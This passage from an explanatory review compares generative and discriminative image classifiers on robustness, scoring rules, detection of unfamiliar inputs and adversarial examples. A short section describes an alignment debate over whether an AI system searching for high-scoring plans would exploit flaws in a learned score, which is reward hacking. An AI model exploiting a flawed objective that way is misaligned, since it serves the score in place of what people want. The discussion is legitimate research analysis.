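The large gap between diffusion and VAR appears here too, but the any-order model beats both. Denoising is therefore not necessary for good results on sketches. SiT's results suggest that it isn't sufficient either, although Sudakov and colleagues note that a different weighting of noise levels might improve SiT. The any-order model was trained on images with a little added noise, but this doesn't explain its score, because a smaller version reached 40.9% on sketches without the noise and 40.6% with it.

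One could defend a broader version of the denoising explanation, that robustness may come from learning to restore images from many kinds of partial information. Sudakov and colleagues show that the any-order objective equals, on average, that of a masked diffusion model, which hides parts of an image and learns to restore them. Hiding tokens damages an image much as noise does. The broader explanation would also fit the row-by-row model, which trains on only one kind of partial information and does worse on sketches (30.1%). But it differs from Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, and nobody has tested it directly.

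*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) comes closest to isolating the effect of training noise. Its experiment kept the discriminative objective, the ResNet-50 architecture and the ImageNet data, but added diffusion-style noise to the training images. The network relied more on shape, but its average accuracy on 17 unusual test sets rose only from 56% to 57%, even with more than three times as many passes through the data. When noise was also added to the test images, accuracy fell to 43%.

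Exposure to noise is thus not enough to make a discriminative network robust. However, a diffusion classifier also learns to remove the noise and averages over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, and this ResNet did neither. Testing a ResNet with similar averaging would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the training objective.

### The same network with different scoring

The scoring rule is easier to isolate because one can change it without retraining. Each pair of rows below uses one set of trained weights. The first two pairs come from Sudakov and colleagues, and the last comes from Chen and colleagues, who used only 100 classes.

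| Network | How it scores a class | ImageNet | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, large | One random order | 67.0% | 28.9% |
| Any order, large | Average over 20 orders | 76.9% | 40.9% |
| Any order, base | As masked diffusion, 20 runs | 66.2% | 23.9% |
| Any order, base | As autoregression, 20 orders | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| VAR, no fine-tuning | One copy of the image | 83.3% | 36.0% |
| VAR, no fine-tuning | Ten noisy copies | 88.3% | 40.4% |

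Changing only the scoring method shifts accuracy on sketches by as much as 12 points, about as much as switching between many of the models. ImageNet accuracy also rises, so part of the gain comes from a better classifier rather than extra robustness. But at least some any-order scores on sketches are high relative to ImageNet accuracy. With only two orders, the large model gets 34.3% on sketches and 72.6% on ImageNet, while the larger DINOv2 model gets 35.4% on sketches and 82.7% on ImageNet.

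Accuracy also depends on how one averages over orders. By the rules of probability, one should average the likelihoods p(x|order, y) and then take the logarithm. Sudakov and colleagues found that taking logarithms first raises accuracy on ImageNet from 76.0% to 81.3%. They suggest this is because the model was trained on the average of logarithms. As with the equal weights in diffusion classifiers, the rule that classifies best does not give the best estimate of p(x|y).

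Discriminative classifiers can also gain from repeated scoring. CLIP compares an image with a written description of each class. In tests by Jaini and colleagues, using 80 wordings of each description instead of one raised its accuracy from 55% to 71%. A comparison that gives one classifier hundreds of runs and the other a single run therefore mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of averaging.

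### Training data

Pretraining data can't explain the differences in the ImageNet comparisons of Chen and colleagues and of Sudakov and colleagues, because the classifiers all learned from the same images. The same is largely true of the benchmark results of Li and colleagues. But the diffusion models and ResNets in those benchmarks differed in architecture, noise and scoring as well as in objective, so the image results don't isolate the effect of the objective. The experiment with the class marker comes closer to isolating it, although it involved text and no denoising.

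Training data could explain much more of the robustness when the diffusion model comes from a text-to-image system. On the 17 test sets of Jaini and colleagues, the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion scored 71% and 69%, far above the 56% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP, which also learned from many captioned images, matched Imagen when it used its 80 descriptions. A discriminative transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on four billion images, reached 80%. Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model, scored only 58%, which fits the idea that diffusion has some advantage over other generative models. But Parti also differs from the diffusion models in its training data, size and text encoder, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

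### Large objects and backgrounds

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) control for the text encoder by comparing a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP) that uses the same encoder for its class descriptions. The image networks and their training still differ, so they are comparing whole systems, not just scoring rules.

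They tested both on photographs with altered backgrounds, using 525 images from 20 ImageNet classes per condition:

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The altered colours and textures cost the diffusion classifier 14.7 and 19.1 points. OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. (Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's loss at about 2 points in their discussion, but their own table gives the larger figures.)

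Part of this difference comes from the starting accuracies, because a classifier at 97.5% makes few errors to begin with. On the stretched scale that Miller and colleagues use to compare accuracies, the texture change lowers accuracy by similar amounts, 0.77 units for the diffusion classifier and 0.68 for OpenCLIP. Removing the background lowers it by 0.48 units for the diffusion classifier but only 0.06 for OpenCLIP. Either the diffusion classifier depends more on the background, or an object on a blank background is too unlike its training images.

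Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up the error over every position in the image. Suppose an image has 4,000 positions, of which a bird covers 400 and the background 3,600. The label "waterbird" lowers the squared error by 0.05 at each position on the bird, compared with "landbird". The label "landbird" fits the background better and lowers the error there by 0.01 per position. The totals are

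400 × 0.05 = 20 in favour of "waterbird"

3,600 × 0.01 = 36 in favour of "landbird"

The classifier chooses "landbird", although the evidence at each position on the bird is five times as strong as elsewhere. Averaging the evidence within each region and then weighting the regions equally would reverse the decision.

An exact log p(x|y) also adds up evidence over the whole image, so the summing is not itself a mistake. But in an exact likelihood, a patch of forest next to another patch of forest would add little evidence, because it provides almost no new information about the class. The diffusion score is not an exact likelihood, so it may count the same background many times, much as naive Bayes counted both "winner" and "prize".

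The same rule should favour large objects, and Fathi and colleagues found that it does. They used artificial scenes with two to five objects, one much larger than the rest, and two captions that differed in one object. When the wrong caption misnamed the large object, the diffusion classifier chose the right caption 95.3% of the time and OpenCLIP 99.7%. When it misnamed a small object, accuracy fell to 58.5% for the diffusion classifier and 76.8% for OpenCLIP. The captions also named the large object first in the easier test and last in the harder one, but the pattern of errors across the image barely changed with word order, so size is the likelier cause.

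The maps of reconstruction error support this explanation less than they seem to. In images with backgrounds, the error was always smaller on the object than on the background. But each map shows the error under one description, while the classifier's decision depends on the difference in error between descriptions, so any error that is the same under both cancels out.

The diffusion classifier was better at tracking which attribute belongs to which object. In a picture of a strawberry and a banana, for example, a classifier might wrongly choose "a yellow strawberry" because the picture contains something yellow. With naturally coloured fruit, the diffusion classifier chose the other object's colour 64.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for OpenCLIP, and the right colour 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for OpenCLIP. The diffusion classifier also had a smaller bias towards the other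 object's attribute in every other category, including shape, size and temperature.

For materials and textures, however, the diffusion classifier was right in only 7.9% of cases, against 25.9% for OpenCLIP, despite its smaller bias. It confused the two objects less often mainly because so many of its answers fitted neither. Fathi and colleagues say that the diffusion classifier was more accurate in every additional category, but their own results for materials contradict this.

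### Better generators and the choice of noise level

Better image generators can be worse classifiers, which would be surprising if robust classification came from modelling images well. As the VAR models of Chen and colleagues grew, their generated images became more realistic, but their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. Chen and colleagues explain that a large model can predict the fine details from the coarse grids even under the wrong label, so the probability of the image rises under every class and the differences between classes are lost. Larger models do not always classify worse, since the any-order model of Sudakov and colleagues classified better at the larger size.

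Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, found a similar mismatch across ten benchmarks that require matching a picture to a caption. The 33 tasks involve objects, attributes, positions and counting. Stable Diffusion 3, the best generator of the three versions they tested, averaged 39%, while the earlier versions averaged 43%. Stable Diffusion 3 beat CLIP on spatial positions, but CLIP was usually better on the other kinds of task, especially counting.

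To find out why, Jeong and colleagues tested the diffusion models on pictures the models had generated. Each model did well on its own pictures, and here the better generators were also the better classifiers. Accuracy dropped on pictures from the other versions of Stable Diffusion, by up to about 40 points for Stable Diffusion 3. It dropped even though all of these pictures came from closely related models and similar captions, so a diffusion classifier can be quite sensitive to a shift in style.

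Much of the problem came from the choice of noise level. With very little noise, the network can restore the picture regardless of the caption, while with a lot of noise its output depends on the caption rather than the picture. Only intermediate levels show whether the caption matches the picture, and the useful range depends on the model and the task. When Stable Diffusion 3 classified pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, its accuracy was zero at more than half of the noise levels.

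Jeong and colleagues therefore learned a weight w_t for each noise level t, using 5% of each benchmark for fitting and another 5% for validation. If e_t(x, y) is the error at level t under caption y, the classifier becomes

p(y|x) ∝ exp(−Σ_t w_t · e_t(x, y))

Using labelled examples to weight the errors at different noise levels raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 from 63% to 98% on a task that requires matching attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a spatial task. The network stayed the same, so the gain comes entirely from the scoring rule. The two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion gained little, probably because equal weights already suited them. But the scoring rule is also a form of logistic regression, with the errors as its features. Fitting its weights to labelled examples is discriminative training, so the resulting classifier is a hybrid of the generative and discriminative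 approaches.

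## Unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen to mislead the classifier

In the tests so far, every image belonged to one of the classifier's classes. In use, a classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of them, and inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. A generative classifier could have an advantage on both if it declined to answer when an input's density was low. It would have to check the density separately, because the posterior computed with Bayes' rule doesn't show whether the density was low. The densities that deep networks learn are also often unreliable for identifying unusual inputs.

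### Confidence where there are no data

For the two Gaussian classes with means −1 and +1, variance 1 and equal priors, the density at x = 10 is 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ under class 1 and 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷ under class 0. Neither class would produce such an input in practice, yet the posterior for class 1 is above 0.99999999, because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is almost 500 million to one. A generative classifier and logistic regression both give this posterior.

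The answer also depends heavily on assumptions that the data provide little evidence for or against. If class 0 has a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, the posterior for class 1 at x = 1 falls only from 0.88 to 0.82. But at x = 10 it falls to 0.51, and at x = 20 it is almost 0.

A classifier can use the density p(x) to detect an unfamiliar input. Suppose one input in a thousand comes from some other source, distributed uniformly between −50 and 50. At x = 10, this source contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ to the density, while the two classes together contribute about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the right answer is "neither". At x = 1, the classes contribute 0.23, so the classifier can choose between them as before. A generative classifier can do this calculation correctly if its densities are right, but a posterior alone doesn't contain enough information.

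### Densities learned from images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on images with Glow, a normalising flow that computes exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then ran it on the house numbers in SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

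Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave house numbers the higher density. So did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a variance 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel, so they sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution. Suppose a model treats every pixel value as an independent Gaussian with variance 1. The average log density of data with the same mean and variance v is then

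−½ log 2π − ½v

per value. Data with a variance of 0.8 therefore score 0.1 higher per value than the training data. Over 3,072 values this adds up to 307, which makes such an image e³⁰⁷ times as dense as a training image.

The toy model gets the direction right, but its gap is only 0.14 bits per value, while the observed gap is 1.07. The rest probably comes from smoothness, because a model that has learned that neighbouring pixels are usually similar will give plain images a high density. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the density of both datasets by fading the images towards grey.

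An image can have high density and still be unlikely to turn up. In the toy model, the densest image has every value at the mean, but a random sample almost always lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from it, because vastly more images lie at that distance than near the centre. A better test would therefore flag densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. This would catch the flat images, but Grathwohl and colleagues cite later work by Nalisnick's group in which familiar and unfamiliar images had indistinguishable densities.

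A generative classifier can still classify well with densities like these, because anything that raises an image's density equally under every class cancels out.

### A classifier trained to model its inputs

JEM, the classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues trained on both p(y|x) and p(x), separates CIFAR-10 images from images of other datasets better than Glow does. The table shows how well several scores do this. Each figure is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random one from the other dataset, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

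| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient of log density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary network, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM does tend to assign lower density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. But on two of the three datasets, the confidence of an ordinary discriminative network detects unfamiliar inputs much better than JEM's density does. JEM's own class probabilities also beat its density on every dataset. So training on p(x) seems to help mostly by improving p(y|x), at least for celebrity faces, and not by providing a reliable p(x). On CIFAR-100 itself, JEM's probabilities also matched its error rate almost perfectly, while the ordinary network was badly overconfident,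 though JEM's accuracy was two points lower.

The gradient score is harder to justify than its results suggest. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that the density should change quickly around a dense point outside the region where samples fall, so a large gradient of log p(x) suggests an unfamiliar input. The opposite is true in the Gaussian toy model, where the gradient has length zero at the densest point and length 55 at a typical sample, so the score would rate a flat grey image as the most familiar. With Glow, the score separates house numbers from images like the training data very well (0.95), but it usually rates celebrity faces as more familiar than those images (0.29).

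### What discriminative networks do far from their training data

There are two well-known results about how ordinary networks respond to strange inputs, and they seem to contradict each other.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a network with rectified linear units assign some class a probability close to 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it ends up in one region and stays there. Every logit is then a linear function of α, and the probability of the class with the largest slope approaches 1. If one logit is 0.2α and the other is 0.1α + 1, the two classes tie at α = 10, but at α = 100 the first has a probability of 0.9999. The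 proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant to soften the probabilities doesn't prevent the high confidence, because the logits still diverge as α grows.

The required scaling is moderate. When the starting image was random noise, a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence at a median α of 8.1, and one trained on handwritten digits reached it at 1.5. The scaled images are no longer valid, because most of their pixel values are too large. But when Hein and colleagues cut the values back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

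Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks become less confident as images differ more from the training data. They hypothesise that predictions drift towards the best constant prediction, the one that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data. They tested this on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, drawings and new subtypes of each class, and measured the size of each shift by how easily a small model could tell the new inputs from the training ones. Predictions came closer to the constant as the shift grew.

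Kang and colleagues attribute the network's drift toward a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs to shrinking features. A trained layer's weights respond mainly to the limited set of directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer and the network's fixed bias terms increasingly determine the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output came close to the best constant prediction.

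The network's drift toward the prior is not evidence that it contains an implicit generative model. A posterior would also return to its prior if an input were equally probable under every class, but the network's output does so because its features shrink, without comparing any densities. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior moves away from the prior as x grows.

Both results can hold because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues scale the image without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change the image's content, and their theoretical analysis restricts inputs to a ball of radius 1. Suppose a familiar image gives a logit difference of 3, or a probability of 0.95. A strange image of normal brightness might match the weights less well and give a logit difference of 0.9, or a probability of 0.71. In a network without bias terms, multiplying that strange image by ten raises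 its logit difference to 9 and its probability to 0.9999.

Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary unfamiliar images fit this account. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which would be 0.10 if they returned completely to the prior. The last column is for networks also trained to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

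| Test images | Standard training | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Under standard training, confidence drifts toward 0.10 on every unfamiliar dataset but stays far above it. The drift disappears when someone searches for an image that produces high confidence. Kang and colleagues likewise list adversarial inputs as an exception to their hypothesis.

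The last column shows that a discriminative network can learn to assign lower confidence to some unfamiliar images without using a density model or losing accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training helps only with images that resemble the noise in some way. It does not help with CIFAR-100, whose natural photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10.

Kang and colleagues suggest using the drift towards a constant prediction to make networks abstain on unfamiliar inputs. They train a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives abstaining the highest reward. A network that drifts towards this prediction will abstain more often, even though its training included no unfamiliar inputs.

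### Small changes chosen to mislead

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. For small colour images, the usual limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. These small changes can have a large combined effect because thousands of pixel values can each move in whichever direction makes an error more likely.

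A generative classifier with perfect densities is not immune. Suppose images consist of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the means of the two classes differ by only 0.018 per value. Together these tiny differences are enough for the exact posterior to be right 97.7% of the time, with typical log-odds of 8 in favour of the true class. Moving every value by 8/255 towards the other class changes the log-odds by

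3,072 × (0.018 / 0.25²) × (8/255) = 28

and the classifier now favours the wrong class by 20. A random change of the same size would typically shift the log-odds by only 0.5.

The density doesn't reveal the alteration either. The altered image's log density is only about 4 below that of an average image of the wrong class, while log densities vary by about 39 among ordinary images of one class. The faint pattern really separates the classes in this invented world, so an accurate model of p(x|y) has to include it.

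Natural images may contain such patterns too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial examples. Each was labelled with the wrong class that the alteration suggested, such as a bird labelled as a bicycle. The classifier still did well on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes that people can't see.

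The essay also describes a case in which the errors come from limited learning. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million examples, it made no errors on ten million new points. Yet most of the axes of its decision boundary were wrong, so there were points on the spheres that it would misclassify. A correct generative model of these classes would not make such errors, because their densities do not overlap. So whether modelling the input should help depends on whether the misleading pattern is a real property of the data or an accident of training.

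### Generative defences

The first generative defences worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lukas Schott and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that compares an input with samples generated from a model of each class. It was still the best defence on MNIST when Grathwohl and colleagues wrote in 2019. Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma (2018) examined whether generative classifiers resist attacks better. As of 2019, none of these methods had worked beyond MNIST. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute this to the lack of good enough class-conditional models.

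Ethan Fetaya, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel were more pessimistic, and called their 2019 paper *Conditional generative models are not robust*. In general, a model can have an excellent average likelihood and still assign the wrong density to rare inputs. Suppose a model mixes the true density with 0.1% of some arbitrary distribution over strange images. Its average log-likelihood falls by at most 0.001, which is too little to notice, but its density on those images could be anything, and an attacker can search for them.

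JEM extended the generative approach to CIFAR-10. Before classifying an image, it can take a few sampling steps from it, which should move an altered image to a nearby, more probable one. Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM against attackers who could account for these steps. It was considerably more robust than an ordinary network even without the steps, and ten steps made it more robust. At many attack strengths, however, it did worse than adversarial training, the standard discriminative defence, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels.

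JEM's robustness may come from how it was trained rather than from modelling the input. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that its training closely resembles adversarial training. Both use gradients to find inputs that strongly activate the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that response. JEM is also difficult to train. Runs regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart them with other settings.

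Diffusion classifiers have since provided the stronger class-conditional models that were missing in 2019. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report that earlier work found them robust to adversarial examples. Other researchers have given them guarantees by adding randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

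R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution, and length is the square root of the summed squared changes. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Moving all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, so this guarantee would not cover it.

The guarantee would also hold for a discriminative classifier. Diffusion models suit the method because they are already trained on noisy images. However, the vote makes diffusion classifiers even slower. Huang and colleagues also say that certified defences often do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained networks do.

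Randomness makes such defences hard to evaluate. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it before a separate classifier classifies the image, looked strong until attackers took the randomness into account. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them.

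The most successful use of diffusion models so far has been to help train discriminative classifiers. The leading method combines adversarial training with up to 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features towards those inside a frozen diffusion model. This improved accuracy on clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the diffusion model isn't needed once training ends.

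Another test measured how robust the diffusion features are by themselves, with the noise fixed so that randomness could not hide a weakness. A linear classifier on these features withstood small changes better than an ordinary network, but fell well short of an adversarially trained one. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to give some protection, but not enough to replace adversarial training.

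### The most face-like image

People working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, have also disagreed about what a classifier's score means far from the data. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One fear behind that argument was that a machine's version of human values might leave out something essential. Grace's counterexample, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts it, is that image generators draw realistic human faces without leaving out the nostrils, although no programmer specified them.

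Critics replied that an ordinary generated face is the wrong test. The right test, they said, is the image that a learned model rates as most face-like, and that image would not look human. Defenders of the analogy answered that image generators don't work that way. They argued that a discriminator learns only the boundaries of a category, so maximising its score gives unnatural images, whereas a diffusion model samples from the distribution of realistic ones. The critics responded that searching for good plans is more like maximising a score than sampling, because the search selects for high-scoring plans and nobody wants a typical one.

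The two Gaussian classes show what separates the two sides. Let class 1 stand for faces, and let β be the weight on the classifier's score relative to the density of the input:

| Procedure | Resulting x |
|---|---|
| Sample from p(x\|y=1) | −1 to 3, 95% of the time |
| Maximise log p(x) + log p(y=1\|x) | 1 |
| Maximise log p(x) + 100 log p(y=1\|x) | 2.5 |
| Maximise log p(x) + 10,000 log p(y=1\|x) | 4.3 |
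| Maximise p(y=1\|x) alone | No limit |

As defenders argue, sampling stays among realistic examples, and a density term restrains the search. But this restraint weakens as the weight on the score grows, as critics point out. It weakens slowly here because the posterior is already close to 1 and can barely increase. A score with no upper limit would weaken it much faster.

The restraint also depends on a good density. Under the Glow models, the most probable image is a flat colour. A face generator can produce an ordinary face when all its random inputs are set to zero, their most probable value, but that makes the input the most probable one, not the image. A powerful search could also look for inputs where both the score and the density are wrong.

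Discriminators in generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an especially poor model of what a face is. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that its discriminator can't tell from real ones. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* discusses a test in which the discriminators of BigGAN, a large GAN, classified over 98% of the training images as real, but only 50 to 55% of new photographs from the same dataset. If they had only memorised the training images, they would have rejected almost all the new photographs, so their output on those photographs seems close to arbitrary. Gwern, a commenter on the post, suggests that a discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image and pushes the generator out of it. If so, maximising the discriminator's score would test something other than resemblance to a face.

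Maximising an ordinary classifier's score produces unnatural images, as expected. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed it until a network assigned the class "car" a probability above 90%. With a standard network, the result still looked like unstructured noise. With an adversarially trained network, it had some structure but was unrealistic, and with JEM, it contained recognisable parts of cars.

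Discriminative classifiers can therefore learn more than the boundaries between classes. An adversarially trained network is purely discriminative, but its score contains some information about what objects look like. Grathwohl and colleagues also cite work that used such networks to generate convincing images and fill in missing parts of pictures. The training procedure seems to matter as much as the choice between modeling p(y|x) and p(x|y).

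*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about whether classifiers can be trained to resist misleading inputs. Yudkowsky expected that any classifier trained by gradient descent would have flaws that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would work given a large enough network and enough data.

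A later experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, which the essay also describes, gives Christiano's side some support. They altered photographs to change the decisions of adversarially trained networks. The changes moved each photograph a distance of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds tended to change their judgements too, although random changes of the same size had no effect.

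The result is harder to extend to the plans of an AI system. Adversarial training assumes that every image within a small distance of a labelled one should get the same label. A search over plans isn't limited to those close to labelled ones, so it can reach plans unlike any that people have judged, and someone would have to supply the correct labels for them.

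## Comparison with reflex-like systems, and with human and animal vision

Some animals respond to artificial objects much as image classifiers respond to misleading images. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The pecking is reflex-like because the chick responds to a few cues by fixed association, without representing what produced them. A system could instead infer what in the world would have produced its input. Researchers disagree about whether deep classifiers more closely resemble this kind of inference or the chick's reflex-like response.

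In the nest, the only thing that looks like a moving red spot is a parent's bill, so the fixed association between the two works. It fails when the cue appears without the parent, which is a distribution shift. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes reflexes as dedicated neural circuits, useful when the response must be instant and can be rigid. A rabbit that hears a wolf needs a longer-lasting reaction that depends on the context.

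The chick's preference for an exaggerated bill does not prove that it has no model of a gull. A generative classifier that relied on the posterior alone could show the same preference, because the posterior can keep rising even as an input becomes less probable under every class, as with the two Gaussian classes.

Deep networks confidently label some patterns that look like no familiar object. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* takes this as a sign that people and current networks classify in fundamentally different ways. But an exact posterior can be just as confident about strange inputs, and people, unlike these networks, can answer "none of these".

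*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) makes a comparison close to the one with reflexes. It opens with Judea Pearl's remark that eagles and snakes have better vision than any laboratory system but cannot build a telescope, which implies that animal-like vision can be excellent. In slides for a talk on the same theme, Darwiche (2017) contrasts model-based systems, which represent the world and reason about it, with function-based systems such as neural networks, which fit a map from inputs to outputs. This distinction differs from the one between generative and discriminative classifiers, because a diffusion classifier is generative but applies Bayes' rule to densities that come from a fitted function.

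In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner rejects the claim that neural networks are brittle and unlike human cognition, arguing that it rests on a biased comparison between networks and people.

### A classifier that only checks small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier built to test how well local cues alone can classify images. BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that each feature depends on only one small patch of the image. A linear layer turns each patch's features into evidence for every class, and the network averages this evidence over all patches, so their arrangement makes no difference. Five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, much as the banded rod attracts more pecks than a gull's head.

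A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each covering 0.6% of the image, put the right class among its top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each covering 2.2% of the image, it did so for 87.6%. The strength of the evidence in each patch hardly mattered, since accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points when Brendel and Bethge replaced it with a yes or a no, using the right threshold.

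The BagNets used both core features and shortcuts as cues. They recognised flamingos by their beaks, which led to confusion with storks. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet also had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. When Brendel and Bethge masked the patches that were most predictive for this BagNet, about 13% of each image, the probability of ResNet-50's leading class fell to 0.29 on average. Masking patches chosen by the best of four methods with access to ResNet-50's internal workings lowered it only to 0.38, so the two networks evidently depend on many of the same parts of the image.

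This agreement does not show that standard networks only add up local evidence. Two accurate classifiers will have correlated scores because both are usually right, and a network can use the same patches as a BagNet while also relating them to each other. Brendel and Bethge tested for such relations by masking patches separately and together. In a BagNet the effects add up, so if hiding one wheel lowers the score by 2 and hiding the other lowers it by 3, hiding both lowers it by 5. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more.

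VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy on scrambled images that people found very hard, falling from 90.1% to 79.4%. This result is partly a product of the scrambling method, which preserves statistics of the network's own features. The method doesn't work for ResNets.

Brendel and Bethge suggest that reliance on local features might explain why networks fail on cartoons, which lack details such as fur. Their experiments show that a classifier can reach high accuracy on ImageNet with very little knowledge of how an object's parts fit together, so testing whether a classifier resembles human vision requires other images.

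### Shape, texture and human errors

Jaini and colleagues compared generative classifiers with people on 17 sets of unusual images. The human data came from 90 observers over 85,120 laboratory trials. Five sets contain sketches, silhouettes and other transformed pictures, and the other twelve contain images with distortions, such as blur, at several strengths.

One set of images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. People had an average shape bias of 96%.

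| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy, 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 description per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
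| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

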